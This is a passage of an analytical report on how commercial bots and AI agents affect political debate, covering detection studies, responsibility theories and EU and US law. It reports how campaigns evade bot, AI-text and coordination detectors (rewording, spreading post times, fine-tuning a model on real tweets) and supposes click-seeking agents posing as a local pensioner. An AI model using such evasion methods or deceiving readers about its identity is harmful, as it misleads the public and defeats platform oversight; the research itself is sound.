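A simple model separates the two. Let xᵢ be one person's exposure to hostile posts, x̄ the average exposure of everyone in the country, and yᵢ the person's dislike of the other party:

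yᵢ = a·xᵢ + b·x̄

Here a is the effect of what the person sees, and b is the effect of what everyone sees. The second includes indirect influences, such as politicians imitating popular posts or relatives repeating them. If researchers cut exposure by d for a small sample, dislike in that sample falls by a·d compared with the control group. If a platform cuts exposure by d for everyone, dislike falls by (a + b)·d. An experiment on individuals can therefore measure a accurately without providing any information about b.

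Cunningham lists several other reasons why the Meta experiments could understate the total effect. The experiments reduced people's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, and the surveys measured attitudes after an average of a month and a half. Facebook had also already reduced partisan content before the experiments began. Taking all this into account, Cunningham roughly estimates that the society-wide effect could be 10 or 20 times as large as the measured effect.

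An effect at the edge of the confidence interval, 0.03 standard deviations, would then become 0.3 to 0.6. That would be a large part of the rise in American affective polarisation, which was about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham writes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of it. That would require a multiplier of about 37, unless the claim covers only the rise since social media appeared.

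But the same multiplication applies to the whole interval, which includes zero and effects in the opposite direction. Multiplied by 20, it runs from −0.6 to +0.6, so the result is compatible with social media having greatly increased polarisation, reduced it or had no effect. The model has the same limitation, since b could be zero or negative. Hostile posts might, for instance, provoke a public backlash that makes politicians more careful. Researchers can't conclude that an indirect effect exists just because the experiments didn't capture it; they need evidence of the effect itself.

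### The case for small effects

Evidence beyond the Meta experiments also supports the sceptics. Political scientists have long found that the media persuade people less than most observers expect. Appel and colleagues found few clear differences between people who had seen posts from profit-seeking networks and similar people who hadn't. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which features an interview with Andrew Guess, concludes that algorithms may not be to blame for American polarisation.

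To support their explanation, Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Cunningham disputes that reading. The experiment's polarisation index included how often people saw news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and people who leave Facebook see less of the news it shows. Without that item, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The experiment found no significant effect on either of its measures of affective polarisation.

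Cunningham concludes that social media probably aren't responsible for most of the growth in affective polarisation in the United States. Polarisation had been growing there for about 20 years before social media existed, and many other countries with the same platforms haven't had a similar rise. Cable television and talk radio also spread a great deal of partisan material, and Cunningham guesses that social media account for about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news.

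Social media could still have a substantial effect without explaining most of a 40-year trend. Sceptics also cite research showing that polarisation between 1996 and 2012 grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. This is strong evidence against a direct effect of social media in those years, but weaker evidence against an indirect one, because people who never go online may still watch television programmes and vote for politicians that have adapted to what spreads on social media.

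## How can an aggregate effect be traced and divided among its causes?

Commercial agents can change a debate without anyone planning it, so the change may have no single source. Tracing it means asking who acted, what their joint activity caused and who is responsible. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For instance, a platform may know exactly which accounts were fake without knowing whether anyone read their posts.

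### Finding automated accounts

Researchers look for automation and coordination at three levels that *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes: accounts, content and whole campaigns. Account-level detectors use signs such as a new profile, a high posting rate or a repetitive routine.

Published scores for bot detectors can overstate how well they work on new accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports scores of about 0.96 to 0.995 out of 1 on two test collections for a detector of accounts run by language models. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) found that very simple rules did nearly as well as the best tools on most collections of Twitter accounts, and that detectors trained on existing collections did poorly on new ones. The high scores came largely from how researchers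 had gathered and labelled the accounts. A harder test would compare bots with people who post just as often.

Botometer, a tool that many earlier studies relied on to identify bots, has made large errors. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Botometer once classed 47% of the members of the US Congress as bots. In May 2019 that rate fell to 0.4%, so a study's count of bots could depend on when the researchers ran the tool. In January 2021 Botometer still misclassified the accounts of Reuters and Bernie Sanders.

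When bots are rare, even a good detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector flags 98% of the bots and 2% of the people. It flags 980 bots and 1,980 people, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people.

### Recognising AI-written text

Short posts give a detector little evidence. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on equal numbers of human and AI-written tweets, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The best detector was 99.9% accurate on tweets by the standard version of GPT-4o. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on 2,000 real tweets, the best accuracy was 71.6%, even though that detector had been trained on the retrained model's own output, which an outsider would rarely have. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%. Human readers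 were right 61% of the time on the standard model and 54% on the retrained one. Retraining a model cost at most $26.

Detectors also go out of date. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts, which are longer and more formal than social media posts. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts by mistake. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one Meta model but 3.8% of those by the next, Muse-Glimmer.

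Collecting examples from every model helped only partly. Using 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught almost everything but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged fewer than 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000 but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Good detectors can also disagree, as Pangram and GPTZero did on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

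Wrong verdicts on single texts matter less for estimating a total, provided that researchers know how common the errors are. Let p be the true share of AI-written pages, s the share of those pages that a detector catches and f the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages, wrongly flags 2% of other pages, and flags 21.5% of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (21.5 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 25%.

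Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate correction of this kind. They estimated false positives partly from copies of the web made before 2022, when there was little AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of the web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021 came from the least connected sites, which include personal pages and the sites of small businesses and local organisations.

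Researchers can measure what a whole population produces but can't reliably tell which members produced it. AI text also isn't evidence of a commercial agent. A charity may write its newsletter with a chatbot, and the owner of a content farm may write every word by hand.

### Coordination, and things that look like it

Campaign-level detectors search for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested several by planting invented campaigns among the real posts of up to 195 public Telegram channels. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which published ordinary posts as cover and pushed the campaign's message up to four times a day. In the table, a score of 1 means that a detector ranked every campaign channel above every real one, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

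| What the detector looks for | Score when the campaign does this | Change in the campaign | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Posts with similar meaning | 1.00 | One vaguer message a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The last two scores are less impressive than they look. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the quieter campaigns. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, the detector had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels offering "alternative geopolitics", 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, with only eight Israeli channels, but the pattern suggests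 that a detector could mistake some political communities for campaigns more often than others.

Those were imitation influence operations, but commercial agents can look coordinated when they aren't. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which language-model agents played the ordinary channels. The agents all ran on one model and reacted to the same news, and the detector's typical similarity score for them was about 40 times that of real channels. None of the detectors could then pick out the planted campaign. Ten thousand bakeries that rent the same marketing agent might look coordinated for the same reason.

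The detectors also misclassified some of a campaign's audience as its members. In each of two simulated runs, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the campaign's story after it appeared in their feeds.

Combining several kinds of evidence may help. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) grouped a text detector's results by user, time and topic, and recovered clear patterns in artificial test campaigns. Campaigns that employ real people are still harder to separate from ordinary users (*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, 2026). This gap is serious here because people run most of the known accounts that post about politics for profit.

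### Why motive is harder to establish

None of these methods measures motive. A farm seeking advertising money and one trying to swing an election can run the same kind of fake accounts, use the same language model and post the same cartoon.

Platforms can see more than outsiders, including internet addresses, login patterns and devices. DiResta, who spent years analysing influence networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that these signals might convince Twitter that somebody was running a network from China. But they didn't always establish who it was, whether the government was directing it or what it was for.

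Payment records or a history of switching sides would be better evidence, though neither is conclusive, since someone with a political cause may also want to be paid.

Motives can also differ along a chain of contracts. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that people using ChatGPT had tried to stir up American opposition to data centres. It linked them to a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. Presumably the company's staff wanted to be paid and the client wanted political influence. By the definitions used here, that makes the campaign an influence operation, like Rally Forge's. But an outsider who saw only the accounts, or even the company's bank statements, could easily have mistaken it for a commercial one.

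### X's 200,000 accounts

Outsiders could check very little of what X announced on 27 August 2026. The company said it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bots. It said around 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", for instance by blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

X named no accounts. It also gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, needs data centres for his AI businesses and that X didn't respond to a request for comment. Musk's interest is a good reason to want independent checks of X's claim, though it doesn't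 prove the claim false.

Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, describes a partial check by Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement. The search could find only posts with that hashtag, and 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200, so some of the others may have received some engagement.

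The motive is just as uncertain. DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. If the other 199,800 were selling goods or fake followers, the posts about data centres could have been a client's order, bait for clicks or a by-product of software that copied trending topics. They would be a side effect in the full sense only in the last case. Outsiders don't have the records that could settle this, though X may.

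The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still records the claim as a harm, stating that the network spread misinformation and harmed communities. A measure of manipulation based on counting such entries therefore partly counts company announcements.

Twitter used to let outsiders look at the evidence. In October 2022 it gave researchers the posts of six networks that it had traced to China and Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes.

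Even full data from X would mainly show who acted. A University of Pennsylvania survey found in early August that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. Ninety posts in January that nobody reacted to can hardly explain that increase. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo made a similar point about the June case, saying that "the debate existed already" (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, 2026).

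### When another farm is waiting

It seems right that accounts nobody read caused almost nothing under the but-for test, but the test can give the same result for a very successful farm, which seems wrong.

Suppose a content farm's posts about migrants reach 13 million people. A rival tracks the farm's audience figures and would have published the same posts to the same audience if the platform had removed the farm. Under a but-for test, the farm caused none of this reach, because the same people would have seen the posts without it. The rival caused none either, because it published nothing.

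The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a way round this in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In Wright's version, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The farm's posts, the ranking system and the users who reshared them were together enough to reach 13 million people, and without the posts the rest would have reached nobody. The farm is therefore a cause and the idle rival isn't. But the ranking system and the users are also causes under this test, and it doesn't measure how much of the reach belongs to each.

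The but-for test remains useful for a platform deciding what to remove. If another farm will take over within a week, removing the first one achieves little, even if that farm has had a large effect. The platform would learn more by asking what would happen without any farms, or without the money that attracts them.

### Dividing 13 million people

This example leaves out the rival for now and assumes the platform knows how many people the farm would reach under different conditions. "No ranking" means a chronological feed, and all the figures are invented.

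| What is present | People reached |
|---|---|
| Farm only | 1 million |
| Farm and ranking | 4 million |
| Farm and resharing users | 3 million |
| Farm, ranking and resharing users | 13 million |
| Any combination without the farm | 0 |

Most of the reach depends on reshares, as it did for the networks that Appel and colleagues studied. The posts would reach 13 million fewer people without the farm, 10 million fewer without the ranking and 9 million fewer without the resharing users. These losses total 32 million, far more than the number of people who saw the posts, because some people are counted more than once. A person who saw a post because a friend reshared it and the ranking system then put it at the top of the feed counts in all three losses.

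In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a division that avoids this double counting. His method brings in the parties one at a time and credits each with the reach it adds. Because that credit depends on the order, the method averages it over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Farm adds | Ranking adds | Users add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, ranking, users | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Farm, users, ranking | 1 | 10 | 2 |
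| Ranking, farm, users | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Users, farm, ranking | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Ranking, users, farm | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Users, ranking, farm | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (millions of people) | 5.83 | 3.83 | 3.33 |

The averages, called Shapley values, add up to 13 million. The method also gives equal credit to parties that contribute equally and none to a party that never adds anything.

This division doesn't settle who is to blame, partly because it depends on which parties are included. If the rival is added as a fourth party that would reach the same people as the first farm, and the two together would reach no more, each farm gets 1.92 million, the ranking gets 4.92 million and the users get 4.25 million. The rival did nothing but gets as much as the farm that published the posts, and the shares of the ranking and the users rise even though neither changed.

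The values also don't reflect what people knew or intended. A pensioner who reshares a post because she thinks a worried neighbour wrote it adds reach just as the farm that made up the neighbour does. Reach also doesn't measure harm, since many of the 13 million may have scrolled past.

Even a platform would have difficulty getting the numbers. The number of combinations rises from eight with three parties to 1,024 with ten, and estimating the reach of each combination requires an experiment or a model. With 10,000 bakeries, a platform would have to sort them into a few large groups, and the choice of groups would affect the result.

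### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who had little to do with the decision, while blaming the whole organisation lets individuals escape blame.

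Thompson preferred to judge people individually, holding them responsible if their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. The fact that somebody else would have done the same doesn't excuse them, so the farm can't defend itself by pointing to its rival.

The argument over operators' responsibility is mostly about what they knew. A bakery owner who tells an agent to raise clicks may not expect it to joke about the mayor, but ignorance is a much weaker excuse after a month of reports showing that those jokes do best. The man behind Britain Today could have found out in a minute what his videos said. Some operators may blame the agent instead. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who applied the problem of many hands to computing in the 1990s, listed blaming the computer as a separate barrier to accountability.

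Model developers are further from the result and rarely know what a particular shop does with a model, but they can test how their models behave when told to compete for attention. If the models invent claims or get into quarrels during these tests, a developer that releases them unchanged can't claim it didn't know about the general risk. It may still reasonably say that the shop chose the goal and the platform supplied the audience.

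Platforms have the weakest excuse, at least after an internal study or an outside audit has shown them what their ranking promotes. They choose the weights, hold the data and can run experiments that nobody else can. The prospect of losing some revenue doesn't force them to keep the feed as it is, though they may argue that competitors would take their users if they changed it.

Users who reshare a farm's post cause some of its reach, but many don't know that a farm wrote it. Their ignorance excuses them for helping a farm, but not necessarily for spreading an insult they could see in the post.

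### Contributions too small to notice

Judging people one by one works less well when each contribution is tiny. The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that each of these "harmless torturers" acts wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people.

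Shelly Kagan instead argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that if many small acts cause harm together, some of them must make a difference, though nobody knows in advance which. Suppose that for every 500 extra quarrels in the feed, one resident gives up on council meetings. Most posts then change nothing, but an owner has a 1 in 500 chance of publishing the one that does. The expected harm of a post is 1/500 of the harm of one resident giving up, the same as the average harm per post. The owner has to weigh that harm against the profit from the post, even though the post will probably do none.

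Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there may be no such decisive act, because pain and irritation can have vague boundaries, as baldness does. In 2019 Mark Budolfson raised the more practical objection that even where thresholds exist, slack in a system can make the chance of crossing one far smaller than the average suggests. He was writing about supply chains, where waste and spare stock can absorb one customer's purchase. A feed also has slack. If a reader sees 50 posts a day and thousands of quarrels compete for those places, one more from the bakery mostly displaces another quarrel.

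Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in its project, regardless of how much difference each person makes. This covers Parfit's torturers and would cover the staff of a farm who each write a few posts, but not 10,000 bakers who have never heard of one another and have no project in common.

Parfit's answer therefore gives the strongest case against individual shop owners, and against users whose single reshares add little, provided that they know or could easily find out that thousands of others are doing the same. Even so, it seems to justify only a mild complaint about each of them, since one owner who stops improves the debate too little for anyone to notice.

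Platforms and many developers can't claim that their contribution is tiny. Changing one ranking weight on a platform affects every reader, and if half of the 10,000 shops use the same marketing agent, one sentence in its default instructions could alter 5,000 posts a day. The same effect can come from thousands of shops that each contribute a negligible amount and from three or four platforms or developers that each contribute a lot.

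### Paying by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years Sindell couldn't show which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills.

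Over many cases, a company's payments under this rule add up to the damages for the harm it caused, though the rule may look unfair in a single case. If a company with 10% of the market harmed ten of 100 equally injured women, it pays the same total by covering 10% of each woman's damages as by fully compensating those ten.

Dividing liability by market share would work poorly for content farms. Many of them are hidden or abroad, so a court wouldn't know the size of the market or be able to collect from everyone in it. How to measure a farm's share is also disputable. Suppose one farm publishes 9,000 posts that a million people see, and another publishes 1,000 posts that nine million people see. The first has 90% of the posts but, if nobody saw posts from both farms, only 10% of the audience.

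Model developers look more like the drug companies, because there are only a few large ones and they keep sales records. But language models differ from one another, as Tang and colleagues' experiment with seller agents showed, whereas all DES had the same formula. Dividing liability by sales would make careful developers pay for harm that a careless one caused. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001). It refused to divide liability for shootings among gun manufacturers by market share because guns aren't identical and the companies had marketed them in different ways.

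It is usually clear which platform was involved. Facebook has records of what appeared on Facebook, so nobody needs to estimate its share of a market. Market shares might help only with effects that spread across several platforms, such as a general decline in trust. Users have no market share because they aren't selling anything, and collecting a few pence from each of the millions who reshared a post would cost more than it raised.

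Sindell also had a tumour, an injury that courts know how to compensate. A town whose feed has become more quarrelsome has no comparable injury, and it would be hard to say which residents should be compensated. Legislators can avoid that difficulty by imposing duties on companies that apply before anyone proves damage, and some now do.

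## Which existing laws reach these effects?

Legal duties usually depend on specifics such as a company's size, a missing label, a lie or a political aim, not on how quarrelsome a feed is. To see what each of these covers, suppose that the 10,000 owners whose agents drifted into local disputes, such as the one over the mayor's parking plan, are all small sellers. Half are in the European Union and half in California, and they all use the same large social network. The accounts carry the shops' real names, and none of the posts defames or threatens anyone.

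### Systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to covering what the sellers do together, and it puts the duty on the network. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that come from how their service is designed, including its algorithms, or how people use it. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", according to the copy of the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

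That wording doesn't require intent. Platforms must also analyse how "intentional manipulation" affects each risk, and Prighter's *Article 34* gives "automated exploitation of the service" as an example. A network would still have to consider its own ranking system, from which the agents learned that jokes about the mayor are profitable, even if it argued that ordinary shops running ordinary software don't intentionally manipulate anything.

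Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, as DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* explains. A platform breaks these rules by assessing a risk badly or doing too little about it, so the European Commission, which enforces them, wouldn't have to prove that the sellers changed anyone's vote, or divide the blame among 10,000 owners.

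The Commission can inspect a platform's offices, demand access to its databases and algorithms, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. If Meta's revenue every quarter matched that of the second quarter of 2026, its annual turnover would be about $243 billion and the maximum fine about $14.6 billion.

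It is much less clear whether the sellers' posts count as a negative effect on civic discourse. The DSA has no general definition of systemic risk, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls its list of topics "broad and ambiguous". The platform also writes the first risk assessment. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Beyond Disinformation*, criticise platforms for overlooking the main threats to democracy in these assessments. A later review, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, assesses whether platforms treat such risks as structural or as the result of misuse. This matters for the sellers because a platform that expects misuse will search for fake accounts, find 10,000 genuine shops and conclude that they pose no risk.

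The size threshold leaves another gap. If the sellers spread their posts over ten networks with 40 million EU users each, none of the networks would have to assess the risk. The ten networks would have 400 million users in total, counting people once for each network they use, compared with about 115 million for X.

The European Commission expects more of platforms during elections. Its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) cover risks to electoral processes. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Platforms must ‘enhance electoral integrity’ under DSA*, the guidelines ask platforms to reduce the "monetisation and virality" of content that threatens electoral integrity. That could affect payments to pages like Britain Today, but applying it to a parking joke in a year without an election would be a stretch.

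### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA could help researchers find out whether the sellers' agents had changed the feed. They can ask for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request data that a platform doesn't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. To get approval from a national regulator, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

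A team could request both the posts a ranking system considered and the posts it showed, since it needs to compare them to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of which posts were available. It might also ask which pages the platform had paid. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem, so the team might not get all the data it requests.

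In the European Commission's view, platforms have resisted even simpler requests. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concerns researchers' access to public data. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

### What the Commission has decided so far

The European Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by 6 November 2026, according to its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. The first, €120 million, went to X in December 2025. The two larger fines went to online marketplaces, €550 million to AliExpress and €200 million to Temu, after preliminary findings about illegal products.

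The decision against X was about transparency. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes a paid blue check mark that deceived users and an advertising archive that researchers couldn't rely on. The Commission also found that X had failed to give researchers proper access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for fixing the breaches, but X is challenging the fine in court with the American government's support (ABC News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

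Two open cases concern civic discourse more directly. The Commission began investigating TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about large disinformation campaigns amplified by bots. In October 2026 the investigation was still running and had begun to draw on evidence from other elections, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). In the other case, the Commission extended a 2023 investigation in January 2026 to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

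The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026 show that it is willing to object to a feed's design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in TikTok's recommendations.

The nearest precedent for a crowd of commercial accounts is the European Commission's accusation against Meta on 3 December. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU, and that Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted them in bulk, often automatically. The Commission didn't have to identify each scammer, because it was judging how Meta had handled the risk from all of them. The sellers' case is harder because their posts are lawful, their accounts are real, and the damage can't be documented as lost money,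 as it can with scams.

### Disclosure

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires some AI systems and AI-made content to carry a notice. These Article 50 rules have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier, but the main rules it postponed were those for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes the transparency duties as "largely untouched". The main exception is that older generative systems have until 2 December 2026 to start marking what they produce.

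Article 50 divides its duties between those who supply an AI system and those who use it:

- Suppliers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Suppliers of systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it.
- Businesses that use AI to make a deepfake, such as a realistic fake photograph of the mayor, must disclose that it is artificial. A lighter duty applies to obvious satire.
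- Businesses must also disclose AI-written text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The labeling rule has no size threshold for sellers, so a bakery with two employees has to label its deepfakes. It probably doesn't have to label its text joke about parking, because it publishes the joke to get clicks, not to inform the public. If the agent wrote a news item about the parking plan, the item might need a label unless the owner read it before publication and took responsibility for it.

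If an agent answers comments, the company that supplies it must ensure that people know they are talking to software. Readers would then know that a machine had written a joke, but not that it did so because such jokes get clicks. Labelling would also not stop thousands of these jokes from crowding the feed.

### Deception

California's 2018 bot law applies only to intentional deception, although it is usually called a disclosure law. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also aims to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

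The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are "not the result of a person", so an owner who writes half of the posts can fall outside it. An owner whose agent never hides that it is automated can also fall outside the law.

The law names both sales and votes, but political bait may involve neither. Suppose a bakery's agent poses as a local pensioner who is furious about parking, because the owner wants clicks. The agent misleads readers about its identity, but it isn't offering them anything to buy, and nobody intends to influence a vote. A prosecutor could argue that the clicks eventually sell bread, but would still have to show that the owner knowingly used a deceptive message for that purpose. The law also puts no duty on the platform.

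Ordinary consumer law covers some of the remaining cases. American federal law prohibits deceptive acts in commerce. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also banned selling or buying fake followers and likes for commercial purposes, if the seller or buyer knows or should know they are fake. The rule applies both to businesses that sell fake likes and to the shops that buy them. The EU forbids traders to pose as consumers, which could cover a bakery's post written as an imaginary pensioner, if the post promotes the bakery. These laws don't stop a bakery from posting an irritating joke under its own name, if the joke isn't deceptive.

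### Political purpose

Most of the EU regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice of who paid for them, how much they paid, and which election or law the advertisements concern. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target political advertisements online, and can't use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions.

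The regulation covers messages by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or the making of a law or regulation, including at the local level. Both bought advertisements and messages produced in-house can count.

A joke about parking may be liable to influence the council's decision, but the bakery's agent designed it to get clicks. The post is probably exempt, because a post must be both liable and designed to influence such a decision to be covered. That might change if the agent found that "vote the mayor out on Thursday" got the most clicks. Authorities consider a message's content, timing and audience as well as its objective, so they would have good reason to treat that post as political whatever the owner intended.

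Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social-issue advertising in the EU in October 2025 because of the EU's regulation on political advertising. If a bakery paid to promote a political joke there, Meta might reject the ad, but the same joke could still spread as an unpaid post.

The AI Act has a similar limit. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but an agent intended to sell bread isn't such a system. American federal election law also depends on purpose, since it treats money spent to influence a federal election as campaign spending. An agent that drifts into politics may therefore have the same effect on readers as a campaign's agent and fall under none of these rules.

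### American limits on new duties

The First Amendment protects most of what the sellers post, including insults to politicians and many false statements. It also protects anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a fine for distributing anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A law requiring disclosure from every automated account that discusses politics would be harder to defend than one limited to deceptive selling.

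The First Amendment may also protect how a platform ranks posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But the Court did not address "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". A system that only predicts engagement might be such a feed. If so, the neutrality that makes its political effects accidental would also weaken the argument that its ranking is speech. Most large platforms, however, both predict reactions and demote posts that break their rules.

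Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects the network from lawsuits over posts by the sellers and their agents, because it prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect the sellers for posts they write themselves, and it probably does not protect them for posts their agents write.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and allowed a lawsuit over a child's death to continue. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another held that Section 230 barred a claim about Facebook's ranking. Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, a platform that calls its feed its own speech to gain First Amendment protection may lose some of its protection under Section 230.

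In August 2025 a federal judge blocked a California law requiring platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, because it conflicted with Section 230. The judge also struck down a California law restricting people from distributing such material, because it violated the First Amendment. Repealing Section 230 wouldn't by itself make the network liable in the sellers' case, since someone would still have to show that a lawful joke had wronged them.

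### A developer's liability

The companies that make the agents' models have few legal duties that cover these effects. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include effects on society as a whole. The EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties lists "harmful manipulation" as one such risk, but describes it as the *strategic* distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't fit agents that drift towards whatever gets clicks without any strategy. Small models, such as those El and Zou trained to compete for likes, may not be subject to these duties.

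The DSA now applies directly to one AI developer, OpenAI. The European Commission designated ChatGPT, with 159.1 million monthly users, as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI must assess the service's risks to civic discourse. The designation probably does not cover a shop's agent that uses an OpenAI model to post on another company's network.

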